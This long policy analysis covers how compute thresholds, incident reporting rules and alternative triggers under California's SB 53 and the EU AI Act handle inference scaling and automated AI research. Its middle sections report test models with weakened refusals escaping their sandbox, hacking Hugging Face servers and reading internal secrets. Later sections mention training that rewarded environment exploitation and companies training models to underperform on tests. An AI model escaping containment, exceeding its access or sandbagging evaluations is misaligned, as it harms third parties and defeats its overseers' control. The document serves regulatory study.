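High inference use can also reflect a large task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests comparing an AI system's cost with what people would charge for the same work. If an AI system uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, it hasn't become less efficient. The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years, so $6.5 million of inference may have been cheap for the work.

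### Whether cost limits the danger

In Ord's example, inference lets a model trained with 10^24 operations perform like one trained with 10^27, which could weaken rules based on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus make such a large jump less likely. Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds, because the most capable systems will probably still combine a large training run with heavy inference.

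*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raises a practical problem for the EU. The AI Act lets the Commission designate models below 10^25 operations, but regulators have probably relied on having only a few leading companies to watch. If reasoning methods let many more companies reach the frontier, the cutoff will matter more in practice while becoming a worse guide to capability.

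The main reply to these worries is that users must pay for inference every time they run a model. If a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. *Scaling inference*, a January 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that terrorists who stole such a model would struggle to pay for enough computing power to get much out of it. This is a good reason not to worry that a small group could run millions of expert-level agents, but it is weaker when an attacker needs only a few successes. Ord points out that someone seeking help with a handful of tasks related to chemical or biological weapons can afford a high price for each, so inference scaling increases the number of models that could provide that help.

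The danger also depends on whether the attacker can check the results. An attacker can find out within seconds whether software that breaks into a computer works. In one of the tasks Wang and colleagues used, agents had to exploit a web browser flaw that the browser's makers had already fixed. The best of ten teams scored about 17% higher than the best of 100 agents working alone. A recipe for a biological weapon is much harder to check without a laboratory, so an attacker who generated 1,000 of them would have no easy way to choose among them.

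The cost argument also weakens as the supply of computing power grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Inference that trains the next model

A developer can avoid paying for long reasoning on every use by training a model on the results. Ord describes the method, called iterated distillation and amplification, as a loop:

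1. Give a model extra inference compute, so that it produces better answers than it normally would.
2. Train a new model to produce answers of that quality without the extra compute.
3. Give the new model extra inference compute and repeat.

Google DeepMind used this loop to train AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. The program started by choosing moves at random. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible positions to find better moves than it could choose without searching. It was then trained to choose those better moves without the search. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it could play at a professional level without searching.

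Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so it was always clear which games the program should learn from. Language models have a comparable signal of success in mathematics and programming, but not in most other work. Ord noted in October 2025 that no AI company was known to have made the full loop work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla found in August 2026 that the conditions for it were in place, because inference was getting cheaper and developers were training smaller models on more data. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is running the loop.

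Suppose a company pretrains a 200-billion-parameter model with 8 × 10^24 operations. The model then makes 1,000 attempts at each of a million mathematics problems, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt, which takes 4 × 10^24 operations. The company keeps one correct solution per problem and trains the model on those, which takes only about 1.2 × 10^22 more. The EU counts the compute used to generate private training data, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the model crosses the threshold. Without the compute used for generation, the total would be just over 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

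Counting the compute works here because the company made a billion attempts. It would make little difference if OpenAI trained its next model on the Navier–Stokes agents' work. Assuming the agents' model used a trillion parameters per token, generating that work took only 2.6% of the EU compute threshold, although it included a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades.

### Counting inference

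Legislators could add inference compute to the training total, but a simple sum would reflect how much a model is used more than how dangerous it is. The Navier–Stokes run would barely change the total for a model already near 10^26 operations. A trillion-parameter model that wrote a trillion tokens a day for ordinary customers would use 10^26 operations in 50 days, even if every answer was short and harmless.

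Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this by counting inference per request and converting any excess into an equivalent amount of training. If a model trained with 10^24 operations used enough extra inference to perform like one trained with 10^26, the law would treat it as crossing the threshold. They admit that this would be hard to enforce in mathematics and coding, where a model trained with only 10^22 or 10^23 operations could reach the threshold through extra inference. When they wrote, hundreds of models were above 10^23 operations and more were above 10^22, too many for regulators to monitor easily.

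Their baseline also needs changing. For the 10^24 model, they put normal inference at around 10^11 operations per request, which is roughly what a model of that size needs to write a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would use about 1,000 times the baseline, so the rule would move almost every such model up by two orders of magnitude.

It is harder to decide whose inference to count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the company that runs it, the user who sends requests, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds agents with it. These can be four separate parties. If a user in Brazil runs 10,000 agents on a downloaded French model, the French developer has no way of knowing. A user of a commercial service can also split a large job between several accounts or providers, so that no single account's or provider's records would show the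 whole job.

Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as some researchers propose for large training runs. Ansari points out that this is harder for inference, because software sends huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring them means looking into what people use AI for. Of the 20 monitoring and control methods Ansari reviewed, 15 already had a basis in commercial technology. None was adequate against a technically capable government that was running the model and wanted to evade them. Regulators could monitor the chips instead, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart.

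The heaviest use of a model may also come years after its release, from a customer who didn't exist when the developer assessed it. A law that changed the model's legal status at that point would impose duties on the developer too late for it to take precautions during training.

Ord suggests keeping the law's threshold of 10^26 operations for pretraining and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This would avoid the need to track use, and the developer would know from the start which threshold applied. But training for long reasoning is now common among leading models, so the lower figure could become the main threshold and cover many unremarkable models.

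Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call to the model, and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. This is easier to apply than counting everyone's use, though for models that anyone can download, the declared budget could only be a disclosure, not a limit. A limit per call would also miss most of what happened in the Navier–Stokes run, since each of 10,000 agents can make many calls without any single call being unusually long. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what teams can do. A useful test would therefore also need to specify how many agents work together, for how long, and whether they can check their results.

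A developer's own use is the easiest to count, because it controls the chips and decides how many agents to run. Any report would have to be quick to be useful, since OpenAI began its effort on 1 September and had the proof on 5 September. By comparison, the EU gives companies two weeks to report that a model has crossed its training threshold, and California's summaries of the risks from internal use are normally due every three months.

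## The Hugging Face intrusion: harm from models still under test

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The model that carried out most of the intrusion had never been on sale, so the case shows that harm can occur before a law's duties apply if those duties begin at release.

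### Dates and models

OpenAI had warnings before its models attacked Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. The attack came two weeks later, on 11 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own.

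GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model both took part in the intrusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report identified the research model as the main driver. OpenAI (2026) described this model as the more capable one and as a prototype "never intended for public release". GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been public already, because OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release was involved and called only the prototype "pre-release". OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks in order to measure their maximum capability.

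Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken out of tests. Anthropic's models had attacked three outside organisations.

### What the state laws required

SB 53 was in force in July, but OpenAI didn't have to report the intrusion to California, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law counts loss of control as an incident only if someone is injured, and nobody has reported an injury. The damage was also far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

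The closest fit is the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but the exclusion might not apply here because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether the models would escape from it. California would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI rather than just getting past its defences, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company deciding within 15 days whether it had to report could reasonably have concluded that it didn't.

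All of this assumes that each model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and OpenAI is not known to have published the figure for either one. California's Government Operations Agency addressed this problem in its November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which, according to Anthropic's McCandlish, found that relying on the 10^26 threshold had kept incidents of this kind out of the law's scope. Anthropic wants a lower threshold, so McCandlish has an interest in the claim, but it is plausible at least for the Claude incidents, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold.

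Lowering the threshold would not have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable, though. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations could have done the same thing, and its developer would still have had no clear duty to report it because nobody was hurt. California would have to change both the threshold and the definition of an incident. Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked state agencies how to change the definition so that companies must report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*).

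SB 53 does reach unreleased models in other ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI's published framework must therefore address risks that arise before release, and the Attorney General can seek penalties if the company breaks its own framework. Whether OpenAI broke it by ignoring the June alert depends on what the company had promised.

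The confidential summaries of risks from internal use would probably have been too slow to help. They cover assessments of extensive internal use, and evaluating a prototype probably does not count as extensive use. Even if it did, a company that sent its summary on 30 June would not have owed the next one until the end of September, 81 days after the attack.

| Duty | What starts it | Did it reach the prototype in July 2026? |
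|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Release | No |
| SB 53 safety framework | Becoming a large frontier developer | Yes, if training took more than 10^26 operations |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | Assessing the risks of internal use | Possibly, above the same threshold |
| SB 53 incident report | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Probably not |
| New York and Illinois acts | In force from 1 January 2027 | No |
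| EU risk, security and incident duties | Placing the model on the market, on a narrow reading | Disputed |

New York's amended act would probably have led to the same result as California's if it had been in force, though the stricter June 2025 version might not have.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the case shows a need for better rules on sharing information. The ten-day gap between the attack and OpenAI's announcement supports this argument. For part of that time, Hugging Face was investigating the attack without knowing which models had carried it out, and no American frontier AI law required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face.

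### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act's lower threshold of 10^25 operations makes it likelier that the prototype was large enough to count in the EU. But the duties that follow may depend on release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis by the legal commentator Zhang Ying, traces this to three definitions:

- A general-purpose AI model does not include a model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market.
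- A provider is a company that puts a model on the market under its own name.
- Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use.

Read together, these mean that a prototype that stays inside the company has no provider, so nobody owes the duties. The Commission's early notification rule doesn't clearly solve this, because a company that never intends to release the model could argue that the rule was written for future products.

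Lawyers took the narrow reading in October, when the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public. They thought the exemption covered testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption has a sensible purpose. Developers have to find out what a model can do before they decide whether to sell it, and a law that treated every prototype as a product would regulate them before they knew what it could do.

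The Commission's best argument against applying the exemption here is based on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model was already on the EU market, its provider had to assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, and the Commission treats later versions built on the same pretraining run as the same model. Those risks arguably included running the model with weaker refusals. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the prototype had acted alone, the Commission could not have relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the harm to Hugging Face could have been identical.

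The Commission may try a broader argument. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research (The Next Web, *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports*, 2026). The company would then have broken the law by preparing inadequately, before any model escaped. This argument fits the Act's aim of preventing harm, but the Commission would still have to explain why a provider must assess a model that the Act may not count as a general-purpose model.

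It could also argue that an evaluation stops being research once the model is inside someone else's computers. That argument has some force as policy, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an experiment. It is weaker as a reading of the Act, because OpenAI was still using the model only for research.

### Whether it was a "serious incident"

Even a provider that the Act plainly covers must report only serious incidents. It must report relevant information about them "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

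The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, so it is hard to call any disruption irreversible. Copying private code might be serious harm to property, but people could disagree about whether it was "serious". The AI Office also counts cyberattacks on a model and cases where a model copies itself out of its provider's control, but this was neither, because the model attacked another company.

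OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion, according to Bastians and Herbosch. Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of it from a blog post may concern the order of events. The company did not file a formal report on the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*) and added that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. In practice, the developer first decides whether to report, and the regulator can question a decision not to only after learning of the incident some other way.

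### The planned investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, The Next Web reports. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of, and whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to Bloomberg's sources. In early December, the Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the replies. Opening a case would not settle whether the exemption applies, but if the Commission decided against either company, the question could reach the EU's Court of Justice.

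Timing may complicate the case against OpenAI. The Act's duties already applied in July, but the Commission didn't gain the power to enforce them until three weeks after the attack. OpenAI might argue that it can't be fined for what happened before then. The Commission could reply that poor risk assessment is a continuing failure, especially if the company kept testing similar models in the same way.

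### Why release matters more when AI does research

A release trigger made more sense when models did little before release. The public faced most of the danger once customers could use a model, so a report on release day came at about the right time. A model that does AI research has large effects before release because it helps build its successor.

Suppose a company finishes model A in January and starts using it for research. A helps the company train model B by May, and B takes over the research. B then helps produce model C, which the company releases in December. A duty that begins at release first applies in December, and only to C. By then A and B have done eleven months of research, some of it on the training methods, code and tests that shaped C. If A had a flaw, such as a tendency to cheat on its evaluations, the company might have built that flaw into C's training before any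 regulator knew about A.

OpenAI's technical report provides evidence for this worry. The company found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. If training strengthens a bad habit in an internal model, that habit can affect everything the model later works on.

Faster research also widens the gap between what companies have and what the public knows about:

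hidden progress = pace of progress × time between internal use and release

If capability rises by 15 points a year on an index like Anthropic's and companies use models for six months before releasing them, the best internal model is about 7.5 points ahead of the best public one. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored almost seven points above the company's best released one, which suggests that leads of about this size already exist. If research becomes twice as fast and the delay stays the same, the lead grows to 15 points.

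Companies have good reasons to release their models, because research is expensive and customers pay for it. But a model that speeds up research may be worth more inside the company than on the market, particularly if selling it would let competitors use it too. Neither the Hugging Face prototype nor the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was publicly available when it did what it is known for.

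The EU and California each cover only part of this problem. California regulates internal use, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25, but its duties may not begin until a model reaches the market. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and used only for its developer's own research could therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

Internal use would be a workable starting point for legal duties, because companies already decide when it begins. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model behaves as intended, before wider use inside the company. The date that wider use begins is about as easy to establish as a release date. However, OpenAI set this requirement itself and can change it.

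### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin describes it as the first major AI company to call for changes to the act. The company wanted two additions:

- Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.
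- They would have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

The first change would remove the need for an injury. Breaking into Hugging Face and copying private code fits OpenAI's description exactly, and it would not have mattered that the prototype was unreleased. Fortune (2026) also stresses that OpenAI asked for a requirement to monitor models during training and testing, in addition to reporting.

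The wording is narrow in other ways. Inside OpenAI's own network, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert. This serious loss of control would not count by itself because no third party was involved. Read literally, the wording would also exclude an attack that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential information. And because the proposal refers to frontier models, it would leave the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

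Monitoring alone would not have prevented the intrusion either. OpenAI was already monitoring the models and received an alert two weeks before the attack, but its staff let the evaluation run. To change the outcome, a law would have had to require the company to stop the test or to tell someone outside the company who could press it to stop. The proposed cybersecurity requirements might have done more, because a properly sealed test environment protects outsiders even when staff misjudge an alert.

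OpenAI's support is useful evidence that a leading developer thinks it can operate under such rules, but weaker evidence that the rules are demanding enough. OpenAI had already expanded its own monitoring after the intrusion, so the new duty might require less extra work from it than from competitors that had not.

### The burden on ordinary research

The main objection to regulating unreleased models is that most are harmless experiments. A company whose AI agents run 4,000 small training experiments a year could not write a risk assessment for each. At one working day per assessment, a single year's assessments would take one person about 17 years. Even a short wait for approval would slow research in which each experiment depends on the previous result.

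Security measures can also slow research. After the intrusion, OpenAI introduced strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". A large company can absorb such a slowdown more easily than a university group or a start-up.

Duties on testing could also discourage the tests that regulators want. OpenAI weakened its models' refusals because it needed to know how dangerous the models could be. A company that tests less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to report, so if each report brought a penalty or bad publicity, the most careful developers could look the worst. California has partly addressed this concern. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

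These objections are strong against rules that treat every prototype like a product, but much weaker against a duty to report when a model has broken into someone else's systems, because a developer whose experiments stay in their test environment would have nothing to report. In November, the Governor of California referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their tests and exploited outside platforms. A state office could handle dozens of reports, and a compute threshold would exempt small experiments from any heavier duties.

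Some critics doubt that the problem calls for AI laws. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports their argument that many of the incidents came from lapses in the companies' own security. On that view, governments should hold AI developers to ordinary cybersecurity standards. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) finds deep flaws both in the companies' security and in how governments oversee AI. This account fits the evidence better, because stronger security might have kept the prototype inside its test environment but would not have corrected training that rewarded agents for exploiting that environment.

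## Triggers keyed to the developer, to capability or to automated research

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a November 2026 report by California's Government Operations Agency, proposes covering companies on grounds other than one model's training compute or release date. Under the proposal, heavy research spending could qualify a company for the strictest duties, outsiders would check models during training, and the state could limit automated AI research.

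Governor Newsom of California commissioned the report in September. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives reasons that include apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. A model that can help with this is dangerous even if it is not among the year's largest.

### What the California report recommends

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that have both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the recommended change, a significant investment in AI research and development would be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue, according to AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. AVERI's description appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions to the report.

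A test based on research spending would cover a rich laboratory with few customers, but perhaps not one whose models are unusually efficient. If spending replaces only the revenue test, the law would still apply only to laboratories that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If spending is enough by itself, the law would cover a laboratory however little compute it used. AVERI's wording fits either version, but the second fits better with what Anthropic's McCandlish says the report found, that the 10^26 threshold had kept serious incidents outside the law.

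The other recommendations, as the Governor of California summarises them, would each need something to set them off:

| Recommendation | SB 53 today | What could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline safety standards set by the state for all AI companies | Large developers write their own rules | Being an "AI company", however the law defines that |
| Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment | No outside check | Something known before training starts |
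| Wider incident reporting | Reports mainly after injury or catastrophe | An incident |
| Emergency shutdown orders | No such power | An emergency |
| Transparency about automated AI research | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The developer's size, or the research itself |
| Authority to cap recursive self-improvement | No such power | A measure of how far AI runs the research |

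If baseline standards applied to every AI company, no developer could escape them by using less compute. A trigger would then determine only whether a company had further duties. But "all AI companies", read literally, could include a two-person company that adapts a downloaded model to answer customers' emails, so the legislature would have to keep the baseline light or define "AI companies" narrowly.

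The shutdown power is narrower than its popular name, "kill switch", suggests. It would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Companies would also have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their own models.

In September, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The report proposes making such oversight mandatory. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Newsom has also quoted, praised the proposal but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who pays the verifiers and who selects them. Those choices matter because a verifier that depends on a developer for its next contract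 has a reason to be lenient.

### Capping recursive self-improvement

The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a scenario in which an AI model "can design its own successor without human input". Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues define it slightly differently in their Carnegie guide, as the full automation of AI research. Both definitions describe the end of a process, and neither contains a number that a regulator could apply before then.

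Suppose AI agents choose and run a company's experiments, write the training code and design the next model, and one researcher approves the plan. The company could argue that it has not reached RSI because a human gave input. If the cap applied only once no human approval was involved, the state would act after most of the change it wanted to control had already happened.

A workable cap therefore needs an earlier measure, an agency to apply it and a specified activity to limit, none of which the governor's definition supplies. The Office of Emergency Services could be that agency, because it was consulted on the report and already receives SB 53's summaries of internal-use risks, but SB 53 gives it no power to restrict research. AVERI agrees with the report that the verification organisations should make monitoring steps towards RSI their first priority. This monitoring would at least give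 the agency evidence before the final step.

One option is to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which research on AI capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% serves customers. If total compute stayed the same, research would have about 30% of its former supply. In the formula Tadepalli uses for Anthropic, where progress depends on labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, the effect with unchanged labour would be:

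0.30^0.45 ≈ 0.58

Software progress would therefore slow by about 42%. Better AI models could offset the slowdown by adding research labour, which would have to grow about 2.7-fold to restore the old pace. In practice AI labour needs compute too, so this would be harder. Because the cap applies to a share of compute, a developer that triples its chips can triple its research compute without exceeding 20%.

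### What California may do in 2027

Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, plans to work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into law, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In a statement published by the Governor of California, Becerra promises quick action on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not on the RSI cap.

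A new law that followed SB 53's timetable would take effect in January 2028. Hashim and colleagues note that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as summer 2027. AVERI wants the governor to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting. The legislature can also pass an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

Congress is considering similar ideas. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November, adds RSI as a category of catastrophic risk. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) labels the fourth of five principles for AI legislation published by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "A Speed Limit to Prevent Full RSI". Enforcing a speed limit requires measuring speed, so federal legislators would face the same problem as California's.

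### Covering the developer

A developer trigger applies to a company because of its size or activities, regardless of the properties of its latest model. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed such a trigger in July 2025. Their sample wording would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. The research must be aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a carmaker that spent $2 billion on self-driving software would probably not be covered.

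They compared AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A regulator can approve a medicine as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a safe financial service can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise argues that the risk from a model depends on how carefully a company trains it, what safeguards it installs and whether it will hold the model back, none of which can be determined from the number of operations used in training.

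The approach also avoids a problem with automated research. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model above the compute threshold that discovers a new architecture, which the company uses to train a model below the threshold. Legislators could cover the new model because of its origin, but they would have to decide whether that rule still applies when people contributed half the idea, or when the new model discovers the next architecture. If the law covers the company, the company has duties regardless of how the architecture was discovered.

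The law also wouldn't have to define a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or using, and file an extra report before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. Such a report could cover a better training algorithm before the company used it. It could also cover how the company protects that algorithm from theft, which a transparency report on one model might omit.

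Companies know their research budgets in advance, and an auditor can check them against invoices and payrolls. Deciding what belongs in the total is harder. A company might count an engineer who improves both the training code and the customer service as half a researcher. It might also accept chips from an investor at a steep discount and report only the price it paid. The law could value donated or discounted chips at market rates.

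Splitting research among subsidiaries is a more obvious form of evasion, but courts already have ways to deal with it. For example, they can consider common control under banking law and treat linked businesses as one enterprise under labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected evasion to be conspicuous because they estimated that only five to ten American companies were at the frontier.

The most serious weakness of a spending trigger is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. A spending trigger will also catch some large companies that spend a lot on mediocre models. Regulating them is wasteful but tolerable if the first duties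 are mostly reporting, since a company with a billion-dollar research budget can afford to write reports.

Dollar thresholds also go out of date, because $1 billion buys more experiments as research gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That seems right while those companies keep increasing their budgets, but it would be less true if AI agents let a much smaller company do the same research.

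Another California proposal, a ballot measure analysed in January by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), would create an AI Safety Commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined partly by whether they do substantial AI research and development in the state. This location test gives companies some reason to move their researchers out of the state, which a test based on worldwide spending does not.

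### Covering the capability

A capability trigger applies when a model reaches a set result on a test. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, proposes that developers spend a quarter of their compute on safety once a model scores 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. If the best score rose by 15 points a year, a model would reach 205 in about 2.4 years, or 1.2 years at twice that pace.

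The main advantage is that the threshold still works when algorithms improve. A model that scores 205 is covered whether its training took 10^27 operations or 10^24, and whether the gain came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation. The score also reflects gains from extra inference if testers let the model use as much as a determined user would. Limits on pretraining loss, such as those Pachocki proposes, would miss some of these gains.

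But a single index is a poor guide to any particular danger. A model that scores 190 overall could still be better at designing viruses than one that scores 205. Legislators could use separate tests for hacking and biological weapons, but each needs a threshold that experts can defend, and somebody has to replace the test when models start to recognise it. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted in 2025 that researchers understood the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, well enough to write them into a trigger. The 2026 incidents have made some of those properties less speculative, but they are still hard to define in law.

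Timing is harder to fix, because firm test results come only after training. A developer can forecast a score, but the forecast could be far off. Dangerous behaviour may also appear partway through training, when it is hardest to measure. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a specified capability level. A company under such a rule would have to know that it was about to reach that level.

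Developers also need to know what the test is. ARI (2026), the advocacy group that had criticised SB 53's lack of verification, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. Unspecified criteria let officials react quickly, but developers can't plan around them and outsiders can't check whether officials apply them fairly.

Gaming is a bigger risk with a capability trigger than with a spending trigger. A company could test its model with weak prompts, leave out useful tools or train the model to underperform. It might also not investigate at all, because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, finding a dangerous property could bring it under the law. This would damage the voluntary research that governments currently rely on for much of what they know.

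Mandatory tests by independent experts would remove most of that incentive, but the law would then have to specify which developers must be tested. Testing every model is impractical, and testing only models already known to be dangerous would miss the dangers the tests are meant to find. Capability triggers therefore work best as a second stage, after the law has used compute, spending or some other simple fact to select which companies to examine.

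### Covering automated research

A research-automation trigger applies when AI does more than a set share of a company's research, or speeds that research up by more than a set amount. It directly targets the process that makes compute thresholds go out of date. It could also apply before a company trains the model that benefits from the automated research, which a capability trigger can't do.

A speed-up is hard to use in law because measuring it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law applied at a speed-up of two, the company and the state could each produce a credible calculation and reach opposite answers. A company founded in 2026 would have no earlier pace to compare against.

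A trigger based on the share of work done by AI needs no historical baseline, but the result depends on how work is measured. If AI writes 90% of the code and people choose every experiment, AI's share could be 90% measured by lines of code and close to zero measured by important decisions. A company near the limit could try to lower its share by asking researchers to approve each of 4,000 experiments a year. At two minutes each, the approvals would take one person about 133 hours and might add very little human judgement.

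Compute records are firmer evidence. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every workload, including its GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) and details such as who ran it, on which model and why. The log must account for all the company's compute, so a company could hide research only by mislabeling it, for example as work for customers. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a determined attempt to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

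Those records show how much compute goes to research, not how much of the research AI controls. A company could spend 60% of its compute on experiments that people designed. The auditors must also separate work on capabilities from other research, but an experiment that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful. The best measure would probably combine the compute log with interviews and a sample of projects in which auditors traced whether people or AI made the main decisions. Auditors would need access inside the company, so the public could verify little of this.

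The threshold would miss a company whose human researchers find a large improvement without much help from AI. It could also wrongly catch a three-person university team that lets agents run nearly all its small experiments, because the team may automate a larger share of its work than OpenAI does. Adding a minimum level of research compute or spending would exempt the team.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Main way to game it | Whom it misses | Whom it wrongly catches |
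|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, from chip records | Splitting training between companies | Efficient developers | Developers of large but ordinary models |
| Research spending | Yes, from the budget | Yes, from accounts | Splitting or undervaluing costs | Capable developers with small budgets | Big spenders with weak models |
| Capability | Only as a forecast | Yes, with access to the model | Hiding abilities or not looking for them | Models whose dangers have no test | Harmless models that test well |
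| Research automation | Partly | Only with access inside the company | Token human approval, false labels | Efficient teams led by people | Small teams that use AI heavily |

### A small laboratory with an efficient model

Suppose a laboratory has 80 staff, $20 million in annual revenue and wealthy investors. It spends $600 million a year on research, and its AI agents do most of that research. Using a method the agents found, the laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations. The model matches the best public models, including at hacking. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the final training run costs about $5.6 million, less than 1% of the research budget.

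| Possible trigger | Does it cover the laboratory? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| A model above 10^26 or 10^25 operations | No | – |
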